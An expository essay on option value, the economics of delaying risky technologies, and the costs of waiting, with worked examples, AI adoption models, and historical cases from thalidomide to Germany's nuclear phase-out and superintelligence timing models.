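Maximin and expected value are both ways to compare options as if people had to choose once and for all, but people can often postpone a choice and know more when they make it. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until then. It supports restraint without any special fear of the worst case. Even someone who cares only about expected value should wait if the information is worth more than what is lost by waiting.

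### A worked example

Suppose a new technology brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 400 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 15 per cent. Nobody can undo the harm. Launching now is worth

0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25.

A government that had to choose today between launching the technology and giving it up permanently should launch it. But suppose the government can wait a year, by which time researchers will have found out whether the technology is harmful. Starting a year later would make both the benefit and the loss a tenth smaller. If the technology proves harmful, the government won't launch it and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.85 × 90 = 76.5, about three times as much as launching now.

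All of this advantage comes from the research. If nobody learns anything during the year, the government faces the same gamble with the gains and losses a tenth smaller, which is worth 22.5, less than launching at once. Amodei made this kind of objection to a pause in 2023, since he thought researchers could learn little about later dangers from the models of the time.

Waiting also loses its advantage if the harm is easy to reverse. If the government could withdraw a harmful technology at a total loss of 50, launching now would be worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 50 = 77.5, slightly more than waiting to learn.

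Real tests can miss harmful technologies. Suppose each year of testing has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a harmful technology that earlier tests missed, and never condemns a safe one. A plan with one year of testing is worth 49.5, and one with two years is worth 56.7. A third year lowers the value to 56.5 and a fourth to 53.3, because each test removes less risk than the one before, while each year of delay still reduces the plan's value by a tenth. The government should launch after two clean results, even though a 4 per cent chance of harm remains. Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, which includes safety tests, involves a similar trade-off.

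### Forests and ring roads

The idea of option value used here comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. A government that preserves a valley can still flood it for a reservoir later, but it can't bring back a flooded valley. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) analyses a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

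A planner who estimates a forest's average future value and treats that figure as certain overlooks her ability to change the plan when better information arrives, so she approves too many irreversible projects. Arrow and Fisher called the value she leaves out quasi-option value. She could correct the mistake by adding it to the cost of immediate development, like a tax. In the worked example it is 54, the difference between the value of waiting with research (76.5) and without it (22.5).

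Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing this amount with the overall case for waiting. Suppose the chance of harm in the example were 1 per cent instead of 15. Research would still add 3.6 to the value of waiting, but launching at once would be worth 95 and waiting only 89.1. In this example, launching immediately is better whenever the chance of harm is below about 2.4 per cent, even if research would show for certain whether the technology is harmful. Arrow and Fisher themselves said that people may have good reason to act irreversibly.

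### When better science justifies less caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that a planner who is indifferent to risk should keep her options open. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether this reasoning supports the precautionary principle when harm builds up gradually, as it does with asbestos or carbon dioxide. In their model, people consume a product that may be toxic, and they choose how much to consume in each of two periods to maximise the expected value of

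*u*(*c*₁) + *v*(*c*₂ − *x*(*kc*₁ + *c*₂)).

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the amounts consumed, *k* is the fraction of the first amount that remains toxic in the second period, and *x* is the damage per unit. The functions *u* and *v* measure people's satisfaction. Nobody knows *x* at the start, but scientists report on it before people choose *c*₂.

Better science has two opposite effects on *c*₁. People expect to make a better choice later, so they worry less about the future and consume more now. But their later consumption will also depend more on what the scientists report, which makes the future less predictable. Prudent people prepare for an unpredictable future by saving, which in this model means consuming less of the product now. The second effect is stronger only if

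−*v*‴/*v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′),

where the primes stand for successive derivatives of *v*. The left side measures prudence, or how much people save when the future becomes less certain, and the fraction on the right measures their aversion to risk. So prudence must be more than twice as great as risk aversion. Even then, the result holds only for certain kinds of preferences or risks.

In a common family of utility functions, people meet this condition only if their relative risk aversion is below 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't show whether the condition holds. When Gollier and colleagues set relative risk aversion at 0.5 in a numerical example, more informative research reduced the best initial consumption from 10 to 4. If people also could not remove any of the toxic stock, the best initial consumption fell below 2. When they set risk aversion at 2,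 better research sometimes justified consuming more.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but finds that it can fail to do so when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, as well as the damage it is meant to prevent. A country that builds expensive pollution controls can't recover the money if the pollutant turns out to be harmless, so the prospect of learning more gives it a reason to delay building them.

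### What people learn only from use

All these arguments assume that people can learn while they wait. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, which comes from the development itself. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down, but an oil company finds out whether there is oil under the seabed by drilling a few wells. If people can learn only by going ahead, the case for going ahead at least a little is stronger.

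Medicines require both kinds of learning. Suppose a drug has a fatal side effect in one patient in 50,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one such death. After a million people have taken the drug, doctors should expect about 20 deaths. Another year of trials of the same size would do little to reveal the side effect.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued broadly against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought that people become safer mainly by trial and error, and that demanding proof of safety in advance amounts to trial without error. In his view, this demand prevents the small failures that teach people how to avoid larger ones, and blocks benefits that come from the same source as the dangers. He preferred resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, to spending heavily on predicting them, though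 he accepted planning ahead for dangers that people understand well.

Wildavsky's argument is strongest for errors that are small, quickly noticed and easy to correct. Asbestos met none of these conditions for workers who fell ill decades after breathing it in. Trial and error also depends on someone surviving to try again, which Taleb and colleagues argue cannot be assumed when the threat is ruin.

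The British writer David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, it is so embedded in economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British commission in the early twentieth century that considered dust from unpaved roads the most serious problem with cars. When the larger problems became clear, people had already built their towns and working lives around driving.

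Under Collingridge's dilemma, a government that waits may not learn enough about a technology, while one that lets people use it may be unable to act on what it learns. He recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can detect early and correct cheaply, and keeping alternatives available.

### Two models of AI adoption

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how quickly society should adopt AI, largely because they disagree about where learning comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unpredictable time. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

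People become more confident as time passes without a disaster. In their main example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20 per cent, and such a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and about 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch when its gain for the year is greater than

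(chance of disaster that year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (value lost if it can't).

Sectors where a disaster would do little damage pass this test first. Adoption therefore begins slowly and speeds up later. In the example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, half of the sectors that switch can't switch back, and a disaster costs each of those sectors between one and five times the output that the technology produces. The last sectors should adopt the new technology after about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

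A better technology should spread more slowly in this example for two reasons. The damage increases with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology can do more harm. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay removes only a small share of the total benefit. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true numbers are very uncertain, so the 40 years are not a forecast.

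They also find that private companies will usually adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. For example, disinformation may harm democracy while earning money for a social media platform. A regulator could tax each sector according to the harm it might cause others, or bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a certain date.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, disputes the assumption that society can learn about AI's harms without using it. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a hidden harm in the first period depends on how widely people use AI, and is zero if nobody does.

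Suppose a technology gains 100 in each period if it is safe and loses 400 in each period of use if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. If nobody can learn more about the risk, a regulator should adopt the technology only when the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. Now suppose the chance is 30 per cent, but full use for one period will show whether the technology is safe, and the regulator can then withdraw it. The first period has an expected loss of 50. The second is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63, because the regulator will continue only if the technology is safe. Adopting it now therefore has an expected value of 13.

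If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic regulator (one who would adopt the technology even without that prospect) more cautious, and can make a pessimistic one bolder. In Gans's model, a regulator who expected to learn nothing would adopt the technology fully at a 15 per cent chance of harm, but the prospect of learning reduces the best initial level of adoption to about 73 per cent. At a 22 per cent chance of harm, a regulator who expected to learn nothing would not adopt it at all, but the prospect of learning raises the best initial level to about 44 per cent. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes initial adoption in his model.

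| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn from use** | Faster | Slower for optimists; may be faster for pessimists |
| **People learn in the laboratory** | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

The decisive difference between the two models is whether learning depends on adoption. Gans's model also supports delay when he assumes that people learn in the laboratory and can't reverse adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They concede that early adoption might help people learn, but add that it might also increase the risks.

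Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Before the public has access to an AI model, testers can ask it for instructions for making a weapon. They can't easily find out how it will affect schools, where students may lose motivation because AI can do their assignments but may also gain a personal tutor. Sam Altman said in an interview that the only way to deal properly with even serious risks is to "ship product and learn".

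Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, concludes that the case for a pause rests on what can be learned during it. It also connects the argument to harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which societies can survive and partly repair. Learning from use would come too late to prevent a permanent loss of control. Someone can therefore accept Gans's model for AI tutors and still want a delay before companies build superintelligence.

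### Staged release and sandboxes

Staged release can provide some of the knowledge that comes only from use while exposing fewer people to harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage rule in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a test on a limited number of users. After the test, it decides whether to permit wider release or withdraw the product.

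In their model, the chance that a test produces useful information is

(*m*/*n*)^*a*,

where *m* is the number of testers, *n* is the number that would guarantee a result, and *a* is less than 1. Suppose *n* is a million and *a* is one half. A test with 10,000 people then has a 10 per cent chance of producing useful information, and one with 250,000 has a 50 per cent chance. The first few testers teach the developer much more per person than later ones do, so a small test can be worthwhile even when full release would be reckless.

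Because developers may be too optimistic, Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this rule to a tax on the harm AI causes. A company that wrongly expects its product to do no harm also expects to pay no tax, so the tax gives it no reason to test. Under their rule, the regulator doesn't need to know what the company believes.

Britain's financial regulator introduced regulatory sandboxes in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of a company limiting access in order to learn about risks first.

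A sandbox suits a product with a specific job, such as the tool that reads chest scans, because doctors can check later whether it missed any tumours. It is less useful for a general-purpose model. Ten thousand approved testers may include nobody who would use the model for fraud, and their experience will reveal little about how millions of users might change an election or the job market. If the developer then gives the model new tools, the test results may no longer apply.

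Limiting the number of users may also fail to limit the harm, as in the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an evaluation. A sandbox for agents like those has to restrict what the model can reach as well as who can use it, for example by cutting off its internet access. The second stage also requires that someone can still withdraw the model, and a company can't get every copy back once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

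### Deaths while people wait

Waiting can be irreversible too, though arguments from option value usually treat launching as the irreversible choice and waiting as the one that keeps options open. A patient who dies during the delay has no options left. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay can also close a window of opportunity. For example, a vaccine may arrive after an epidemic has passed.

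Suppose each unit in the worked example stands for 1,000 lives. If the technology is safe, a year's wait leads to 10,000 deaths, so the expected loss is 8,500 lives. If it is harmful, finding out prevents 400,000 deaths, so the expected number of lives saved is 60,000. Waiting is still much better, but only because the expected number of lives saved is larger than the expected loss.

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument that a short delay matters little leaves out people who die during the delay. Their model represents society as a single household that lives forever, so it can still enjoy benefits that arrive late. Faster progress in medicine would make the delay more serious for the people who die waiting, even if the delay made little difference to the total benefit over all future time.

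A regulator can sometimes reduce this loss by choosing the first users carefully. Patients who will probably die before a drug trial ends have the least to lose from taking the drug early, and if they consent, doctors can learn from their treatment. This works when only the patients are at risk. Their consent would not be enough for a treatment that might start an epidemic, because other people would share the risk.

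## Counting the benefits lost to delay

A regulator who holds a technology back to learn about it needs to know what benefits people lose because of the wait. In the AI debate, opponents of a pause tend to say this loss is very large, while supporters often don't count it. People can roughly estimate the loss by separating the benefits that arrive late from those that never arrive and those that people would have had anyway.

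### Postponed, lost and replaced benefits

Pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs, and in its most common form many patients die within three to five years of diagnosis. Suppose a new drug would stop the scarring, but a regulator delays it by a year. A woman who learned of her illness last month will probably live long enough to take it. Most of her benefit is only postponed, although her lungs will have more scars by then. A man who dies during the year loses the whole benefit. A third patient receives a lung transplant that would keep him alive even without the drug, so he loses little from the delay.

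The harm from the delay therefore includes all of the second patient's loss, part of the first patient's and almost none of the third's. Someone who counts every patient with the disease will overestimate the harm.

A simple estimate of the delay cost is a product of three numbers:

*N* × *s* × *d*

Here *N* is the number of people affected each year, *s* is the share whom only the technology would help, and *d* is the number of years of delay they actually experience.

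About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI led to a therapy that averted 1 per cent of these deaths, and a one-year delay in AI postponed the therapy by a full year, the cost would be

62,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 620,000 lives.

If trials and manufacturing let only a quarter of the delay through, *d* would be 0.25 and the cost would be about 155,000 lives.

Long trials don't reduce *d* by themselves. If every drug needs six years of trials, a drug discovered a year late also reaches patients a year late. The delay shrinks only when something other than discovery is holding the drug up. For example, when drugs have to queue because hospitals can run only so many trials at once, a drug discovered a year late may spend less time in the queue and reach patients only three months late.

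The share *s* should be the share of deaths the therapy averts once it has spread as far as it will, even if it spreads slowly. Suppose it averts 0.2 per cent of deaths in its first year, 0.4 per cent in its second and so on, up to 1 per cent in its fifth. A year's delay puts the world 0.2 percentage points behind in each of those five years. That is 124,000 lives a year, or 620,000 in total, the same loss as a year's delay would cause if the therapy reached everyone at once.

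The value of *s* is lower if other routes would have saved some of the same patients. If ordinary research would have saved a third of them by then, 155,000 becomes about 103,000. The formula also counts all deaths equally, although averting a death at 85 usually adds fewer years than averting one at 5. Multiplying the result by the average number of years gained per death averted gives the loss in life-years, which models of life extension use instead.

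### What AI might add to medicine

The result depends mostly on *s*, and nobody has a record to estimate it from for advanced AI. The table shows how many lives would be lost to a one-year delay in AI under different assumptions.

| Share of deaths that AI would avert | A quarter of the delay reaches patients | All of the delay reaches patients |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1 per cent** | 15,500 | 62,000 |
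| **1 per cent** | 155,000 | 620,000 |
| **10 per cent** | 1.55 million | 6.2 million |
| **50 per cent** | 7.75 million | 31 million |

Amodei's expectation that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years belongs near the bottom of the table. If he is right, the "extra year or two" he wants for safety work could lead to between about 8 million and 62 million additional deaths, unless the slowdown delays medicine by much less than it delays AI.

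Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, opposes a pause and has argued that it could contribute to about a billion premature deaths if it delayed major medical discoveries by a decade. At the present rate, about 620 million people die in a decade from all causes, including accidents and violence. The toll would approach a billion only if the lost decade fell around the middle of the century, when the United Nations expects roughly 90 million deaths a year, and if the discoveries would have prevented nearly all of them. Barnett's figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate, although even a tenth of it would be an enormous loss.

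Results published in 2025 and 2026 are much more modest. One of the most advanced drugs designed with generative AI is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for pulmonary fibrosis. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging, but the groups were so small that chance could explain much of the difference.

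Insilico took only about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to choosing a molecule. People first took the drug in 2021, and larger trials still had to follow the one published in 2025. AI therefore shortened the discovery stage, which already took less time than human trials. Most drugs that enter human trials also fail, including some found with AI. In May 2025, Recursion abandoned a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

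The evidence is stronger for AI that reads scans. In the Swedish MASAI trial, more than 100,000 women had breast screening either with AI support or with the usual reading by two radiologists. In results reported in 2025, radiologists with AI support detected 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent fewer readings. Results reported in 2026 showed about 12 per cent fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI-supported group, though the trial could establish only that AI support was no worse on this measure. Detecting more cancers does not necessarily prevent more deaths, since some small tumours would never have caused harm.

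In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers with official records. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, but the researchers found no clear effect on earnings or hours. The data ended in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone, so they are weak evidence of what companies gain from the models of late 2026.

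A limit on training more powerful models would leave most of these benefits in place. Swedish hospitals use a specialised program to read mammograms, and nobody in the dispute over pacing has proposed withdrawing it. Doctors and chemists could also keep finding new uses for the models they have. Pacing would delay only the benefits that future models would add, and present evidence could lead us to overestimate or underestimate them.

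The length of the delay is easier to estimate. In the model by Lifland's group, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If useful capabilities are also delayed by three days, and AI would avert 1 per cent of deaths, the result is about 5,100 additional deaths if the whole delay reaches patients, or about 1,300 if a quarter of it does. Under the same assumptions, a ten-year halt would result in between 1.55 million and 6.2 million additional deaths.

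### Drug approval after 1962

Thalidomide is the best-known case in which restraint worked. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women in many countries took it for nausea. More than 10,000 babies had malformed limbs or other damage. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve it because the company had not shown that it was safe. She first worried about nerve damage. While she waited for better evidence, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to the birth defects. The United States had only 17 known cases, most of them from tablets the company had given doctors to try out. Americans lost very little by waiting, because they had other sedatives.

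In 1962, Congress passed a law that required companies to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effects by using the size and growth of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. The actual number fell from around 40 a year to about 16, and Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law. He also found little sign that the law had kept ineffective drugs off the market. He estimated that it harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines would have.

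Peltzman's critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before the 1962 law and also fell in countries without a similar one. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas made a better comparison in 1978. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law did real damage, but that Peltzman also blamed it for some decline that would have happened anyway.

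His view that ineffective drugs were rare is also doubtful. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that it had approved before 1962, it judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Patients who take a useless drug lose money and may go without one that works. On the other hand, thalidomide does not support the case for the 1962 requirement, though it is often cited for it, because Kelsey stopped the drug under the old law, which already required evidence of safety.

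The pharmacologist William Wardell studied medicines that reached British patients years before American ones. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Related drugs turned out to be safer and do prevent deaths after heart attacks, so Wardell was right about the group of drugs, though not about practolol. An estimate of the benefits lost to delay can wrongly include a harmful drug if it is made before the side effects are known.

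### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified crop whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype in 1999, but environmental groups opposed the crop and governments were slow to approve it.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated the cost of this delay in India. They measured it in disability-adjusted life years, which count healthy years that people lose through early death or illness. Vitamin A deficiency costs India about 2.3 million such years annually. In a deliberately pessimistic forecast by other researchers, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them, or 9 per cent. Over ten years, the formula gives

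2,300,000 × 0.09 × 10 ≈ 2 million healthy years.

The headline figure of 1.4 million life-years reflects a discount rate of 3 per cent, which gives less weight to later years. Some people have mistaken the figure for a number of deaths.

Wesseler and Zilberman also asked what the Indian government would have had to believe for the delay to make sense. Their model includes the value of waiting for information, a concept Arrow and Fisher introduced. If there was an even chance that the fears would prove groundless, and finding out would take ten years on average, the government would have had to put the possible harm at $1.7 billion or more. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this figure as an indicator of the opposition's economic power. The calculation by itself cannot show whether the fears were reasonable.

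The weakest input is *d*. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that farmers could have planted the rice in 2002, but critics objected that breeders still had no variety ready years later. If a good variety would have taken until 2007 even without special regulation, the estimated loss falls by half. Their reply, *Golden Rice* (Wesseler and Zilberman 2016), defended the date as the one experienced breeders had expected and argued that regulation itself had slowed the breeding. Because each genetic modification needed its own expensive approval, scientists worked on a single version of the rice instead of testing several at once. This is plausible, but the loss attributed to regulation then depends on how a breeding programme that nobody carried out would have gone.

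Other critics said that children could get vitamin A from capsules, fortified food or a better diet. Proponents conceded that the rice would be unnecessary wherever affordable alternatives reached everyone, and noted that deficiency had fallen in the Philippines. Deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite years of such programmes, so in India the alternatives provided only part of the benefit expected from the rice.

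### Reactors closed after Fukushima

After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, all of the country's reactors stopped. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels to replace them, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared changes in electricity use and deaths across regions where prices rose by different amounts. It found that higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that about 1,280 more people died in very cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities studied.

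Neidell and colleagues count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation after the accident and a projected 130 from radiation. If the rest of Japan reacted as the cities they studied did, the shutdown killed more people within four years than the accident did. However, the evacuation was also a precaution, so the deaths it caused are partly a result of restraint too. Many of the victims were elderly or ill people whom the authorities moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. The deaths from cold should also be compared with the deaths from future accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, not with those from the accident that had already happened. The government could have prevented some of the deaths from cold without restarting any reactors, by helping people pay for heating.

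Germany reacted to Fukushima by closing ten of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about power plants, demand, weather and fuel prices to predict how much electricity each plant would produce with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and the researchers estimated the social cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of this came from deaths caused by air pollution, which the Washington Examiner reported in *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The newspaper reported benefits of at most $2 billion a year from avoided accidents and waste.

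In the journal version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year but kept the conclusion, which a simple calculation supports. If a major accident would cost €300 billion, the closures had to remove an annual risk of between 1 and 2.7 per cent to break even. For ten reactors, that means one such accident every 375 to 1,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. German reactors would therefore have had to be at least ten times as dangerous as the world average.

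emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary from the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that coal and imports replaced most of the nuclear output, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that the closures encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster. Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher interviewed in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, thought it more important to ask how much nuclear power the world should have once it has given up fossil fuels. His question matters for *d*, because the closures cause extra deaths only until clean sources would have replaced the coal anyway.

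Estimates of the total differ widely. The 2025 preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* attributes 5,800 avoidable deaths to the policy. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from WePlanet, an environmental group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives 24,000 by March 2026. A steady 1,100 a year since 2011 would come to about 16,500. Each figure depends on what Germany would have done with its coal plants if it had kept the reactors. Closing coal plants first would have avoided most of these deaths, so they resulted as much from the order in which Germany closed its plants as from giving up nuclear power.

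### Warnings that people ignored

Missed hazards can do far more harm. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' health, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. Dutch researchers estimated that a ban in 1965, when scientists suspected but had not proved that asbestos caused a rare cancer, would have spared about 34,000 people in their country compared with the actual ban in 1993. Their estimate has the same form as the formula for delay cost, but the delay was in protection rather than in a benefit.

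A fair account must also subtract the benefits a ban would have lost. Asbestos slowed fires in ships, theatres and schools, and some of those fires would otherwise have killed people. By 1965, though, builders could use mineral wool and other substitutes for most purposes, so a ban then would have lost few of these benefits.

Substitutes matter even more in the case of leaded petrol. Companies began selling it in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. In 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and doctors warned at a government conference the next year that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Sales resumed in 1926 after a brief investigation, and Algeria, the last country to end them, did so in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. General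 Motors' engineers had known in the 1920s that alcohol also prevented knocking. Restraint would have made fuel somewhat more expensive, but hardly anyone would have gone without a car.

Both histories appear in the European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013), which collects cases where scientists or doctors noticed a danger early and governments acted late.

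### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The first volume of *Late lessons* covered only missed hazards. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts. They compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and accepted four of them.

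A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases failed this test because the danger was real. In another third the evidence was still unsettled, and the researchers put long-term use of mobile phones in this group. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine did not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though frightened parents in Britain refused it.

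The accepted cases are the labelling of saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, a 1976 programme to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. About 40 million people had the swine flu vaccine before it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and some died as a result. Only the first two false alarms restrained a technology that would have been safe enough. In the other two cases, the government used technology too eagerly.

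Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed hazards and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their review shows that critics of regulation have exaggerated. A handful of books supplied most of the 88 alleged false alarms, and the science doesn't support many of them. But the review can't establish how common false alarms are, because the count would rise from four to more than 30 if all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless and regulated.

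The definition also depends on whether the risk was real, not on whether the restraint did more good than harm. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, whatever the controls cost. Nuclear power doesn't count as a false alarm, partly because serious accidents do happen and partly because American utilities also had financial reasons to stop ordering reactors. By that standard, Germany's reactor closures could never be a false alarm, even if they killed ten times as many people as they saved. The definition also leaves out medicines that companies never developed because approval cost too much, since nobody raised an alarm about them.

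### How the cases are chosen

People who collect cases of missed hazards usually start with a proven disaster and look back for early warnings. They nearly always find some, because somebody has warned against almost every technology. Suppose scientists warn against 1,000 technologies, 50 of the warnings are correct, and governments ignore them all. A historian who studies the 50 disasters will find an ignored warning in every one and may conclude that governments should have listened. But governments that heeded every warning would also have restrained 950 safe technologies. The historian would miss this by studying only the disasters.

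Critics of regulation choose their cases in the opposite way, starting with a technology that turned out to be useful and looking for the officials who delayed it. Officials who delayed something dangerous prevented the injuries that would have proved them right, so their decisions rarely appear on any list. Thalidomide is an exception only because other countries sold it. If Germany had also refused it, no one would have known about the birth defects, and Kelsey might appear in Peltzman's story as a bureaucrat who kept a popular sedative from American women.

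A fairer method is to choose the decisions before knowing how they turned out. Researchers could take every drug that companies submitted in a given year and follow each one, whether the regulator approved, delayed or refused it. For refused drugs, they would need results from countries that approved them, as Wardell did when he compared Britain with the United States. Neidell and colleagues made a similar comparison between regions of Japan where electricity prices rose by different amounts.

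If AI were halted worldwide, no country would go ahead with it and show what benefits the others were missing or what harms they had avoided. A reader of the economist Robin Hanson made this objection when Hanson argued from past cases that blocking a technology is harmful. Those cases were regional, so people could see what happened where the technology went ahead. Governments that agreed to a global pause could still write down beforehand which benefits they expected to lose and by when, then compare that forecast with what existing AI systems had achieved by each date.

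## How long to wait for superintelligence

Researchers have no countries to compare, so they have had to rely on models to estimate how long to wait for superintelligence. The models compare the deaths that occur during a delay with the risk that the delay removes. The results differ enormously, mainly because the models differ in whose lives they count. A person-affecting view considers only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the decision. An impersonal view also counts the good lives of possible future people, which makes human extinction far worse than the deaths of the eight billion people now alive.

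### The impersonal case for patience

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that anyone who wants as much total good as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Bostrom did see a reason to hurry. If people could one day settle other star systems, those systems could support vast numbers of good lives, and every year of delay loses some of them. But an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, would lose the whole future. He estimated that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

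The figure is so large because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1 per cent of the total, and a delay of a few decades would hardly matter. Bostrom noted even then that someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to hurry, since those people might live long enough to benefit.

His estimate shows how much delay a reduction in risk is worth, but not that waiting would reduce the risk. People who wait also face other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Binder added these in 2021 in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) In this model, humanity's chance of coming through safely is

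*e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*),

where *h* is the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, *t* is the number of years people wait, and *p* is the chance that launching the AI at that point ends in catastrophe. People should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than *h*.

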